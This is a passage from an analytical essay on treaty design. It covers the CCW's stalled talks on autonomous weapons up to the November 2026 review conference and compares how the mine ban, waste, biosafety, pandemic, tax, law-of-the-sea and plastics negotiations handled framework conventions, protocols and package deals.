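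The mine ban took effect in March 1999, less than two and a half years after Axworthy's invitation. No other treaty discussed so far imposed its first specific duty as quickly. That count slightly understates the time it took, because governments had already spent two years discussing mines in the CCW. The ban is also much stricter than Protocol II for the states that joined. They may not use, make, keep or trade anti-personnel mines, and they must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten.

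About 160 states belong to the mine ban treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan do not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. States that border a major military power therefore find it harder to stay in a treaty that the power has not joined.

Governments went outside the CCW again to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. In November 2006, the CCW's parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban, so Norway organised separate talks. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin, and it entered into force in August 2010.

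The CCW parties meanwhile kept working on a cluster munitions protocol, with strong American support. Their 2011 draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. Fifty states rejected it. Most of them supported the Dublin treaty and feared that a later, weaker agreement would make the weapons acceptable again. US officials replied that the 1980 cut-off alone would have banned more than two million American cluster munitions.

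The governments that vetoed the protocol wanted stricter rules, and the veto may have been a mistake. The Dublin treaty does not bind the countries with the largest stocks, but the protocol might have. However, weapons made before 1980 were already over thirty years old in 2011, and armies would probably have scrapped many of them anyway. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine from 2023. None of the three had joined the Dublin treaty.

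### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW parties agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of governmental experts then took over. Its later mandates edged towards a text without settling what the text would be:

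- In 2021 the parties asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as the UN (2022) records.
- In 2023 they asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding the instrument's legal nature, according to the UN (2025).

The group also treated its draft as a package. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) notes that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government could reopen any sentence until the last day.

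The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, they described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. The definition excludes weapons if the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and the time. The report calls for responsible human command, limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. It also covers bias in AI models and soldiers' tendency to trust machines too much.

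The ICRC objected that this mostly restated general principles of the law of war. It wanted two bans that the experts had left out of the final text, one on autonomous weapons aimed at people and one on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. Many governments had supported the second ban.

Support for a treaty grew while the text became weaker. By the count of WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. On 29 October a committee of the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, called on the CCW parties, by 163 votes to five with nine abstentions, to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and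 North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

### What the governments wanted

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding document would be best because governments could apply it at once, without waiting for ratifications, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

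The argument about speed has some force, since the tobacco parties' guidelines also reached every party at once, but the American timetable weakens it. The United States wanted a first version by the end of 2029. Seven other states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft protocol in 2027. If that protocol took three years to enter into force, as Protocol V did, it would bind its first parties in about 2030.

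Russia gave less detail. It had long maintained that the existing law of war is sufficient, and it preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines, according to Magnus Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Løvold covered the talks in Geneva and openly sympathises with the treaty's supporters.

Those supporters urged haste partly because armies were already using autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The seven states argued that governments should settle their remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. In the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026), Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, pointed out that the technology was becoming accessible beyond a few advanced states. He also wanted rules that would assure governments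 that restraint would not harm their security.

Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the November conference, proposed a compromise timetable for a protocol. The mandate that the parties eventually adopted kept Schialer's deadline but not the protocol:

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
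| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The 2026 conference began with a dispute that had little to do with AI. Russia objected to the European Union using its speaking time as an observer to condemn the war in Ukraine, and wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that similar Russian objections forced the parties to hold their 2024 annual meeting informally. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the annual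 meetings on mines and on explosive remnants of war, held the week before the 2026 conference, ended without adopting agendas.

On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the conference agenda too. The parties never adopted one, but they discussed the mandate anyway. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. About a dozen of them wanted the one-year deadline. But by Thursday evening, all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".

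The main source for the last two days, which took place behind closed doors, is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The text changed roughly as follows:

1. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". It would specify and codify existing law and add further rules "where appropriate".
2. The framework protocol became an ordinary protocol.
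3. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
4. The presumption disappeared.
5. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. The CCW was already a framework, so a framework protocol would have put a second framework inside the first.

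Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation maintained that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Delegates privately suspected that this was a tactic. The United States also opposed a mandate for a binding treaty, although it had joined European governments in criticising Russia's conditions on observers.

In the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the parties asked the experts to work out an instrument by consensus, without deciding its nature in advance. The experts are to consider how existing law applies, what would help governments carry it out, and whether that law needs to be codified or developed. They must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group meets next from 1 to 5 March 2027 and reports to the parties in 2028.

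Governments disagree about how bad this result is. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Moving from listing elements to drafting an instrument is progress, though only a small amount for three years' work. Losing the word "negotiate" may matter less than the argument over it suggests, because the General Assembly has used "elaborate" in mandates that led to binding treaties, including one on organised crime. But those mandates specified a convention, while this one leaves the legal form open. In 2028 any single government can block a recommendation for a protocol.

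### Which did the damage, the umbrella or the consensus rule?

The United States and Russia resisted a protocol, even though the umbrella design would have let them stay out while the others adopted it. That option should have made agreement easier. They presumably resisted because a protocol under a convention they belong to would create a standard that allies, courts and voters might hold them to.

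The same convention would probably have produced a mandate to negotiate if it had used majority voting. Ninety-eight states wanted a binding instrument, more than the 86 needed for two thirds of its 128 parties, though some of the 98 may have been observers. Consensus also allowed Russia to halt several meetings over an unrelated dispute. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that consensus in the CCW has changed "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

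The convention contains a partial way around this. Under Article 8, if a majority of the parties agree to a written proposal for a new protocol, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots urged governments to use this route if the November talks failed. Negotiations could then begin, but they might still fail. The conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way governments adopted the convention in 1980, which was by consensus, so opponents could claim a veto over the final text instead of over the start of negotiations.

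Consensus rules can also hold up a single comprehensive treaty. The nuclear test-ban treaty is a single detailed text, negotiated by consensus until India blocked its adoption in 1996. Its supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. The treaty has still not entered into force.

So the consensus rule did more damage than the design, but outvoting the United States and Russia would not have changed their positions, because they do not want binding limits on weapons they are developing. The rule did keep the other governments from making a treaty among themselves, and it wasted a good deal of their time.

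The umbrella treaty may also have added to the delay by giving reluctant governments a place to keep talking, while the others had a reason to keep waiting. Supporters of the mine ban left the CCW talks within months of a disappointing result, and Norway announced its own talks on cluster munitions almost as soon as the CCW had failed to act. But governments have stayed in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons for thirteen years, perhaps because each new mandate was slightly better than the last.

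### The case for staying in the convention

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel all belong to the CCW, which its defenders regard as its main advantage. 日本時事新聞 argues that if China, Russia, North Korea and the United States all stayed outside a new treaty, Japan would accept limits while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. The Japanese government argued in 2024 that rules would work only if the states with advanced technology took part, and said it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones.

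The mine rules are the best evidence for this view. All six powers just named accepted the amended Protocol II, which is weaker than the mine ban, and none of them has joined the ban. But joining the CCW does not bind a state to all of its protocols. The United States accepted the ban on blinding lasers nearly fourteen years after it joined the convention.

The value of an autonomous weapons treaty without the major powers depends on who comes to use the weapons. Many countries had laid mines, so a ban among 122 countries could prevent a lot of injuries even without the United States and Russia. If only a handful of advanced armies could build autonomous weapons, a similar treaty would achieve little beyond stigma. But Musa remarked that the technology is spreading, and the wider it spreads, the more useful a treaty among willing countries becomes.

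Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW. They could do this while continuing to negotiate within the CCW, as governments did on cluster munitions from 2007. This risks a repeat of 2011, when the states with a strong treaty of their own blocked the only text that the major powers would accept.

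## Pandemics, waste and tax: when the hard part is put in a later text

The talks on autonomous weapons have lasted thirteen years without producing a binding rule. Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, argues that governments create some international bodies with this kind of result in mind. In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020) he calls an institution empty if its mandate leaves it unable to make policy or carry it out.

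Dimitrov studied three cases. The first is the UN Forum on Forests, which governments set up in 2000 without the power to adopt binding rules, after failing throughout the 1990s to agree on a forest treaty. The second is the Commission on Sustainable Development, which spent two decades reviewing the promises of the 1992 Rio summit before governments replaced it in 2013. The third is the 2009 Copenhagen Accord on climate change.

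Dimitrov thinks such institutions help governments in two ways. They hide the failure of a negotiation, because delegates can announce that they have created something. They also weaken later demands for action. As he explained on the Ecopolitics Podcast, governments can reply that they have already established an institution and need nothing else.

It is hard to prove that governments intended this. Canada and several other countries had wanted a forest treaty and accepted a forum because they could get nothing better. The same weak mandate can suit some governments and disappoint others. The Copenhagen Accord is also a doubtful example, since it included a promise of $100 billion a year in climate finance and governments carried much of the accord over into the Paris Agreement.

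None of Dimitrov's cases is a framework convention. The parties to a framework convention can usually adopt protocols, so if it stays empty, they have failed to use a power they had. This can happen in three ways:

- Governments never agree on a protocol. The autonomous weapons talks have got no further than this, and talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001.
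- Governments adopt a protocol, but too few of them ratify it for it to enter into force.
- The protocol enters into force without the states whose conduct matters most.

### A waste protocol that never entered into force

Under the 1989 Basel Convention, a country that wants to export hazardous waste must notify the importing country and wait for its written consent. The parties left liability for damage to be settled in a later protocol, which they adopted in December 1999 after six years of negotiations.

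Under the protocol, whoever notifies the authorities of a shipment, usually the exporter, is liable for damage until the disposal company takes possession and becomes liable instead. This liability is strict, meaning that victims need not prove fault, but it has a ceiling. The companies must carry insurance for it. Anyone who causes damage through negligence or by breaking the convention's rules is liable without a ceiling.

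The protocol needs 20 ratifications. The depositary's record, the UN Treaty Collection's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation*, lists only 12 parties, the latest having joined in April 2019. Thirteen states signed in 2000, ten of them European, but only Colombia ratified. The other 11 parties are African and Middle Eastern countries that acceded later.

The rules on scope help explain why so few states have joined. If only the importing country is a party, the protocol covers only damage that occurs after the disposal company takes possession. So if a poor country joins but the countries that send it waste do not, it makes its own companies liable and gains no new claim against the foreign exporter. A rich country that joins exposes its exporters to claims and gets little in return. Governments have also complained that insurers do not offer the cover the protocol requires. The convention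 bans most waste trade with non-parties, which gives states a reason to join it, but the protocol has no such rule.

At the meeting that adopted the protocol, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and the United States refused to accept a compulsory compensation fund. Many delegates were keen on "any agreement, rather than no agreement", according to India Environment Portal's *Talking in riddles*. This comes close to Dimitrov's idea of hiding a failed negotiation, though the delegates may simply have hoped that ratifications would follow.

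Liability rules in the 1989 text might have caused the whole convention to fail. The consent procedure has operated without them for over thirty years. In 1995 the parties adopted an amendment that bans hazardous waste exports from rich to poor countries, but it entered into force only in 2019, according to the Pacific environment agency SPREP.

### A biosafety protocol without most of the big exporters

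The Cartagena Protocol, the first under the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers living modified organisms such as genetically modified seeds. Before the first shipment of a seed meant for planting, the importing country must receive a notification and assess the risk. It may refuse the seed even if the science is uncertain. The big grain exporters insisted on a lighter procedure for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade. Under that procedure, a government that approves a new crop posts the details in an online clearing house, and importing countries decide under their own laws whether to accept it.

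Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol in January 2000, and it entered into force in September 2003. It had 173 parties in July 2026, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026). But the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol* lists the United States, Argentina, Canada, Australia, Chile and Russia among the non-parties. Argentina, Canada and Chile signed but never ratified. The United States cannot join because it never ratified the parent convention.

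Farmers planted 209.8 million hectares of modified crops in 2024, according to AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025). Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* (2026) lists 75.4 million of these in the United States, 23.8 million in Argentina and 11.7 million in Canada. These three non-parties had about 53% of the world's area. Brazil, a party since 2004, had another 32%. China is also a party, and its area grew by 79% in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026). So most of the big exporters, but not all, are outside the Protocol.

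The absence of major crop exporters from the Cartagena Protocol does less harm than the absence of large emitters does to a climate treaty. An importing government can demand a risk assessment under its own law when seeds arrive at its port, wherever the exporter is based. Importing countries are more exposed when an exporting country challenges their decisions. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about Europe's slow approval of modified crops. In 2006 the panel declined to take the Protocol into account because the three countries had not joined it.

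The Cartagena parties also adopted a supplementary protocol on liability in October 2010, and it fared better than the Basel one. It entered into force in March 2018 and has 55 parties, including the European Union, Japan and India. It is less demanding, because governments must be able to make a company repair damage to biodiversity but can largely decide how victims may claim compensation. Rich countries seem willing to ratify a later text on liability if they can keep most of their own law.

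### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's members opened talks on a pandemic treaty in December 2021, after rich countries had bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024. A WHO draft from that month shows they were treating the text as a package deal. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. By then, the United States had withdrawn from the talks and was leaving WHO.

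By then governments had agreed on rules for prevention, surveillance, research and medical supplies. But they had agreed only on the outline of a system for Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), which is meant to work roughly like this:

1. A country that detects a dangerous pathogen quickly shares samples and genetic sequences through laboratories and databases.
2. Manufacturers that take part sign contracts with WHO.
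3. In a pandemic, each of these manufacturers aims to make available to WHO 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests it is producing against the pathogen. At least half of this share is a donation, and the rest is for sale at affordable prices.
4. WHO distributes the products according to need.

Governments left the details to an annex. In the resolution adopting the Pandemic Agreement, the World Health Assembly (2025) noted that under Article 31 states can sign only after the Assembly has adopted that annex.

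### Why states made signature wait

Developing countries wanted the benefits settled first because samples are one of the few things they have to bargain with. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO, complaining that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. During COVID-19, African scientists shared the sequences of new variants while their countries waited for vaccines. Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025* (2025) argues that the annex is urgently needed so that low-income countries are not left with nothing again.

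If the Agreement had entered into force without the annex, these countries would have taken on new prevention and surveillance duties, which rich countries particularly wanted, while the benefits were still under discussion. Rich countries would then have had less reason to make concessions. Something similar happened under the Basel Convention, where exporting countries could use the consent procedure for decades without accepting liability. Countries with large drug companies also had reason to wait, because they would probably not have wanted to sign before knowing what their companies would owe.

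It also matters that the later text is an annex rather than a protocol. Third World Network (2025), a group that campaigns for developing countries, points out that the annex is an integral part of the Agreement. A government that joins the Agreement therefore cannot stay out of the annex, whereas it could stay out of a protocol, so governments are in effect negotiating one package deal in two rounds.

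### The talks in 2026

The negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. The Assembly also allowed for a special session as early as the end of 2026, but people close to the talks thought this unlikely.

In July the African Group proposed a "federated" model and the European Union a "hybrid" one. Both include laboratories coordinated by WHO, recognised databases and legally binding contracts. They differ over where laboratories and databases should hold samples and sequences, the conditions for sharing them, and when a user starts to owe something in return. This last point is difficult because anyone can copy a genetic sequence. If a company can download one anonymously, WHO may find it hard to make that company share its vaccines later. Requiring users to register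 first would help, but it could slow research during an outbreak.

Governments also disagree about the contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 states, many of them African, submitted drafts of standard contracts. The annex could include complete contracts, or it could set binding minimum requirements and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer afterwards. The latter would postpone some of the hardest questions again.

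In September the negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases could take part. According to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), positions were getting closer, but a few delegations saw no reason to rush. In the same month one of the Agreement's architects warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the talks on the main text, joined the leadership of the annex talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

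The latest round of negotiations ended on 13 November. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments again promised to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

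### What the link has cost

No part of the Agreement binds anyone yet, including the rules that governments settled in 2025. Once the Assembly has adopted the annex, the Agreement will need 60 ratifications. Greenup and Morich (2025) warn in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* that this could take years. If governments adopt the annex in May 2027 and the Agreement then enters into force as quickly as the tobacco convention did, its first duties will begin in early 2029. That date is optimistic, because the tobacco convention needed only 40 ratifications.

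That would be just over seven years after the mandate, which is no slower than ozone or tobacco. The link accounts for about two years of the delay, and perhaps less, because many developing countries might have refused to ratify an agreement without the benefits. But if a pandemic starts before 2029, governments will face it without the rules they agreed on years earlier.

In June 2024 the World Health Assembly amended the International Health Regulations, WHO's existing rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. The changes took effect for most members in September 2025, because a government that did not object in time counted as having accepted them. The amendments introduced a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but nothing comparable to the 20% share of production.

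Governments could have let the agreed parts of the Pandemic Agreement take effect first, but developing countries would have lost leverage. The delay was probably necessary to get any binding benefits at all, though it will have achieved nothing if the annex fails.

### The tax convention and its simultaneous protocols

Governments negotiating a UN framework convention on tax are writing its first two protocols at the same time as the convention, to try to avoid a gap between the general text and the specific ones.

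International tax rules date from the 1920s and mostly let a country tax a foreign company only if the company has a physical presence there, such as a factory or office. A digital company can earn a great deal from a country's customers without one. In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a reform through the OECD, but implementation stalled. Developing countries also felt that the OECD neglected their interests. Nigeria and the African Group began a UN process with a General Assembly resolution in 2022, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). That process includes two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones, and one on preventing and resolving tax disputes.

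Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that the negotiators have published formal drafts of all three treaties. Their sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and is due to end on 10 December. Three more sessions will follow in 2027, and the texts are due at the General Assembly that September.

Negotiating the texts together lets governments see what the convention will lead to before they join it, and lets them trade concessions between the protocols. A country with many multinationals might accept wider taxing rights for others in return for a reliable way to settle disputes. But the protocols will be separate treaties, so a government could later ratify the one it likes and ignore the other. Governments can't do this with the Pandemic Agreement and its annex, because the two are linked.

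Simultaneous protocols do not solve the problem of absent states either. By Bajpai's count, eight countries voted against the terms of reference for the talks, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. The United States, home to most of the largest technology companies, objects to the move away from consensus and has said it will reject the results. Other countries can still tax what these companies earn from their customers, much as importing countries can inspect American seeds. But several have tried this with national taxes on digital services, which caused friction with the United States. A protocol that the United States did not join would not protect them from retaliation.

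Governments have negotiated conventions and their protocols at the same time before. This worked for the Mediterranean and for conventional weapons, mostly on subjects where governments already agreed. In the ozone talks, they gave up on the protocol in 1985 and adopted only the convention. They could do the same in the tax talks in 2027.

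## The law of the sea and plastics: negotiating everything in one package

In 1958 states at a UN conference in Geneva divided the law of the sea among separate conventions on the territorial sea, the high seas, fishing and the continental shelf. The tax negotiators are now dividing their subject in a similar way. In 1973 states started again and began negotiating a single treaty on the law of the sea.

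### Why one treaty replaced four

The 1958 conference could not agree on the width of the territorial sea, the coastal strip where a state has nearly the same authority as on land. In 1960 a second conference fell one vote short of adopting a compromise of six nautical miles, plus six more for fishing. Negotiators at the third conference had both failures in mind (United Nations, 2014). The four 1958 conventions also let states choose which ones to join, and the one on conserving fish stocks attracted the fewest parties.

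By the late 1960s, dozens of newly independent states wanted rules for the sea that they had helped to write. Mining companies were interested in lumps of metal ore on the deep seabed, which belonged to nobody. In December 1970 the UN General Assembly decided to convene a new conference in 1973 (Ochem and Debski, 2021, *Historical development to the 1982 United Nations Conventions*). According to a chronology on vLex, the Assembly wanted a single comprehensive treaty because it considered the oceans' problems interrelated.

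Negotiators could not, for example, settle the width of the territorial sea without also settling the rules for straits. If every country could claim a territorial sea of twelve miles, more than a hundred straits would lie entirely within coastal waters, where submarines must surface and foreign aircraft need permission to fly. The United States and the Soviet Union would not accept the twelve-mile limit without a special rule for straits.

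### How the package worked

| Subject | What many coastal and developing states wanted | What the naval and industrial powers wanted | Rule of 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | A wide one | A narrow one | Up to 12 miles |
| Straits | Control over passage | Free passage for warships, submarines and aircraft | A right of passage that coastal states cannot suspend |
| Fish and oil offshore | Control out to 200 miles | Freedom to sail and fly there | Coastal states control the resources; others may sail and fly through |
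| Deep seabed | An international body that mines for everyone's benefit | Access for their companies | Both |

The naval powers accepted wider coastal zones in return for passage through straits. Landlocked countries and those with short coasts gained little from that exchange, but under the seabed rules they would receive a share of mining proceeds.

The seabed compromise worked like sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The new International Seabed Authority would choose one half and reserve it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The applicant could mine the other half. Because it did not know which half it would get, it had good reason to divide the area fairly.

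Delegates agreed not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts to reach consensus. Unlike the climate negotiators, they had a voting rule they could use if consensus failed. An isolated government could delay the conference but risked being outvoted.

The conference began without a draft. In 1975 the chairs of its three main committees each wrote a text that no government had accepted, and delegates negotiated from these instead of from dozens of rival proposals. Anyone who wanted a change had to show that the new wording was more likely to win consensus. A United Nations introduction to the convention describes how small groups worked on specific issues. The chairs' texts became one composite text in 1977, and its third revision, in September 1980, was titled *Draft Convention on the Law of the Sea*.

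Finally, Article 309 of the United Nations convention prohibits reservations unless another article expressly permits them. A state may make a declaration when it joins, but the declaration cannot change the legal effect of any provision. Without these rules, a country could have claimed its 200-mile zone while rejecting the right of passage through its straits.

### What the package cost

The Reagan administration reopened the seabed rules in 1981. It objected that companies would have to sell their technology to the Enterprise, that the Authority could limit production, and that later amendments could bind the United States without its consent. Other governments offered too little to satisfy it, and the United States insisted on a vote. In April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to four, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against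 it.

The United States did not join the convention, but in 1983 President Reagan proclaimed a 200-mile zone and announced that the country would follow the convention's navigation rules as customary law, which binds states because they generally practise it. Tommy Koh of Singapore, the conference's president, had insisted that no state could pick the parts it liked. But the ban on reservations binds only states that join, so the United States could keep most of the package without accepting the rest.

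The convention needed 60 ratifications, nearly all of which came from developing countries. According to the United Nations treaty record, it entered into force on 16 November 1994, twelve years after signature. The first binding duties took effect almost 24 years after the General Assembly's decision, a longer wait than under any other treaty discussed so far. James Sebenius, who worked on the American side of the talks, later drew lessons from them about climate negotiations.

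The 24-year figure overstates how long much of the text took to have an effect. Governments began claiming 200-mile zones in the 1970s, while the conference was still meeting, and in 1985 the International Court of Justice treated these zones as customary law. The zones spread early because they benefited coastal states. The seabed rules, which required concessions from rich countries, had no comparable effect before 1994.

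By 1990 both sides had reason to renegotiate the seabed part. Metal prices had fallen and no company was about to start mining, so the Authority could now expect little revenue. Without the industrial countries, developing countries would also have had to pay for the Authority themselves. The General Assembly adopted a new agreement in July 1994, four months before the convention took effect. It removed the compulsory sale of technology and the production limits, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council.

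The 1994 agreement does not formally amend the convention, but states must read the two together, and the agreement prevails where they conflict. Any state that has joined the convention since 1994 has also accepted the agreement. Most industrial countries joined after the agreement, and the convention now has about 170 parties. President Clinton signed the agreement, but the US Senate has never voted on either text. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law alone.

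### How the comprehensive treaty grew

States have since negotiated two more agreements under the convention, and the United Nations now prints all three alongside it.

| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Open to states outside the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | 1994 | 1996 | No |
| Fish stocks that cross boundaries | 1995 | 2001 | Yes |
| Biodiversity of the high seas | 2023 | January 2026 | Yes |

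The 1982 text only required governments to "seek" to agree on conserving fish such as tuna, which swim between national zones and the high seas. The 1995 agreement requires cautious catch limits when the science is uncertain and lets one party's inspectors board another's fishing boats on the high seas. The United States has been a party to the 1995 agreement since 1996, though it has not joined the convention.

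The high seas agreement of 2023 fills another gap in the convention, which obliges states to protect the marine environment but gives them no procedure for creating protected areas outside national waters. Under the agreement, the COP can create these areas by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, although a party may opt out on limited grounds. The Global Observatory's *How to Design an Effective Plastics Treaty in the Face of Uncertainty* (2025) notes that governments adopted the agreement by consensus. It entered into force more than ten years after the General Assembly decided in 2015 to develop it.

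The law of the sea convention therefore works partly as a framework whose general duties were made specific decades later. Its drafters had not planned this and gave the parties no regular meeting with power to adopt protocols, so the General Assembly had to start each new negotiation. Governments still had to bargain later despite having written one very large treaty, and they completed the additions no faster than most protocols.

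### The plastics mandate and the breakdown in Geneva

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, the UN's main forum for environment ministers, called for a binding treaty on the "full life cycle of plastic". It hoped for a text by the end of 2024 (UNEP, *Fifth Session (INC-5)*, 2024). The UNEP secretariat then compared two designs, a detailed convention and a framework with protocols. According to a summary by IISD, a research institute that follows environmental talks, the secretariat thought a framework would suit the changing science but would depend on governments' continued goodwill, which could change with each election.

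The environmental group WWF (2021) argued that the climate and biodiversity conventions showed the need to get things right from the start. IUCN (2022), the international conservation union, suggested a hybrid of the two designs. Governments set out to negotiate one detailed plastics treaty as a package.

The main dispute is over whether the treaty should address how much new plastic companies make, as about 100 countries want. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers reply that the mandate covers pollution and not production. They would lose sales if companies made less plastic, because plastics come mostly from oil and gas. Governments also disagree about a list of products and chemicals to phase out, and about funding. Developing countries want a new fund with regular contributions from rich countries, which prefer existing funds, voluntary payments and private partners.

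Talks in Busan in December 2024 missed the deadline. The resumed session in Geneva in August 2025 drew 183 countries, and IISD's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) describes its collapse:

1. Four working groups spent over a week on a draft that grew steadily longer, until even the titles of articles contained disputed words in brackets.
2. On 13 August the chair, Luis Vayas of Ecuador, replaced it with his own text, which omitted production altogether. Dozens of delegations objected.
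3. The next day about 15 countries tried to build a package out of production, finance, plastic products and voting rules.
4. Vayas issued a revised text shortly before one in the morning on 15 August. Japan complained that it did not adequately reflect the small group's work.
5. A few hours later he adjourned the session, with no agreed text and no date for another.

A chair's text had helped the law of the sea conference because it gave delegates a common starting point years before the conference ended. Vayas presented his text with two days left in the plastics session, and many delegates felt that he had discarded their work.

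The plastics negotiators also have less to trade. Naval powers and coastal states wanted different things from the oceans, so each could give way on one subject and gain on another. The oil producers mainly want the treaty to leave production alone, and more environmental aid would hardly compensate Saudi Arabia for lost sales. Money might persuade poorer countries with plastics industries, but it probably could not settle the central dispute over production.

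Delegates had no agreed voting rule to fall back on either. At the Paris session in 2023, opponents challenged the draft rule allowing a two-thirds vote, and the committee has never applied it (Bryce 2026, *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*). WWF (2025) cites the law of the sea as a precedent for voting. But two thirds of the countries in Geneva would have been 122, and only about 100 supported production limits, so a vote might not have passed them. Bans on particular products have better prospects, since WWF counts 133 countries in favour of its main demands, which include such bans.

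### The text for Nairobi

The negotiators elected a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, in February 2026. He has since met informally with the heads of delegations in Nairobi and Bangkok. On 1 October CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reported that he thought governments could reach agreement when formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

Cordano's latest working paper, released around the start of December, adds an article on scope. Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* quotes a passage under which the treaty would not apply to "[levels of] production" of raw plastic. Governments can keep the bracketed words, which would exclude only limits on the amount produced, delete them, which would exclude production as a whole, or reject the passage. Cordano describes the paper as an attempt to bring everyone together, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair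 seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste, while the United States wants one focused on waste management and reuse.

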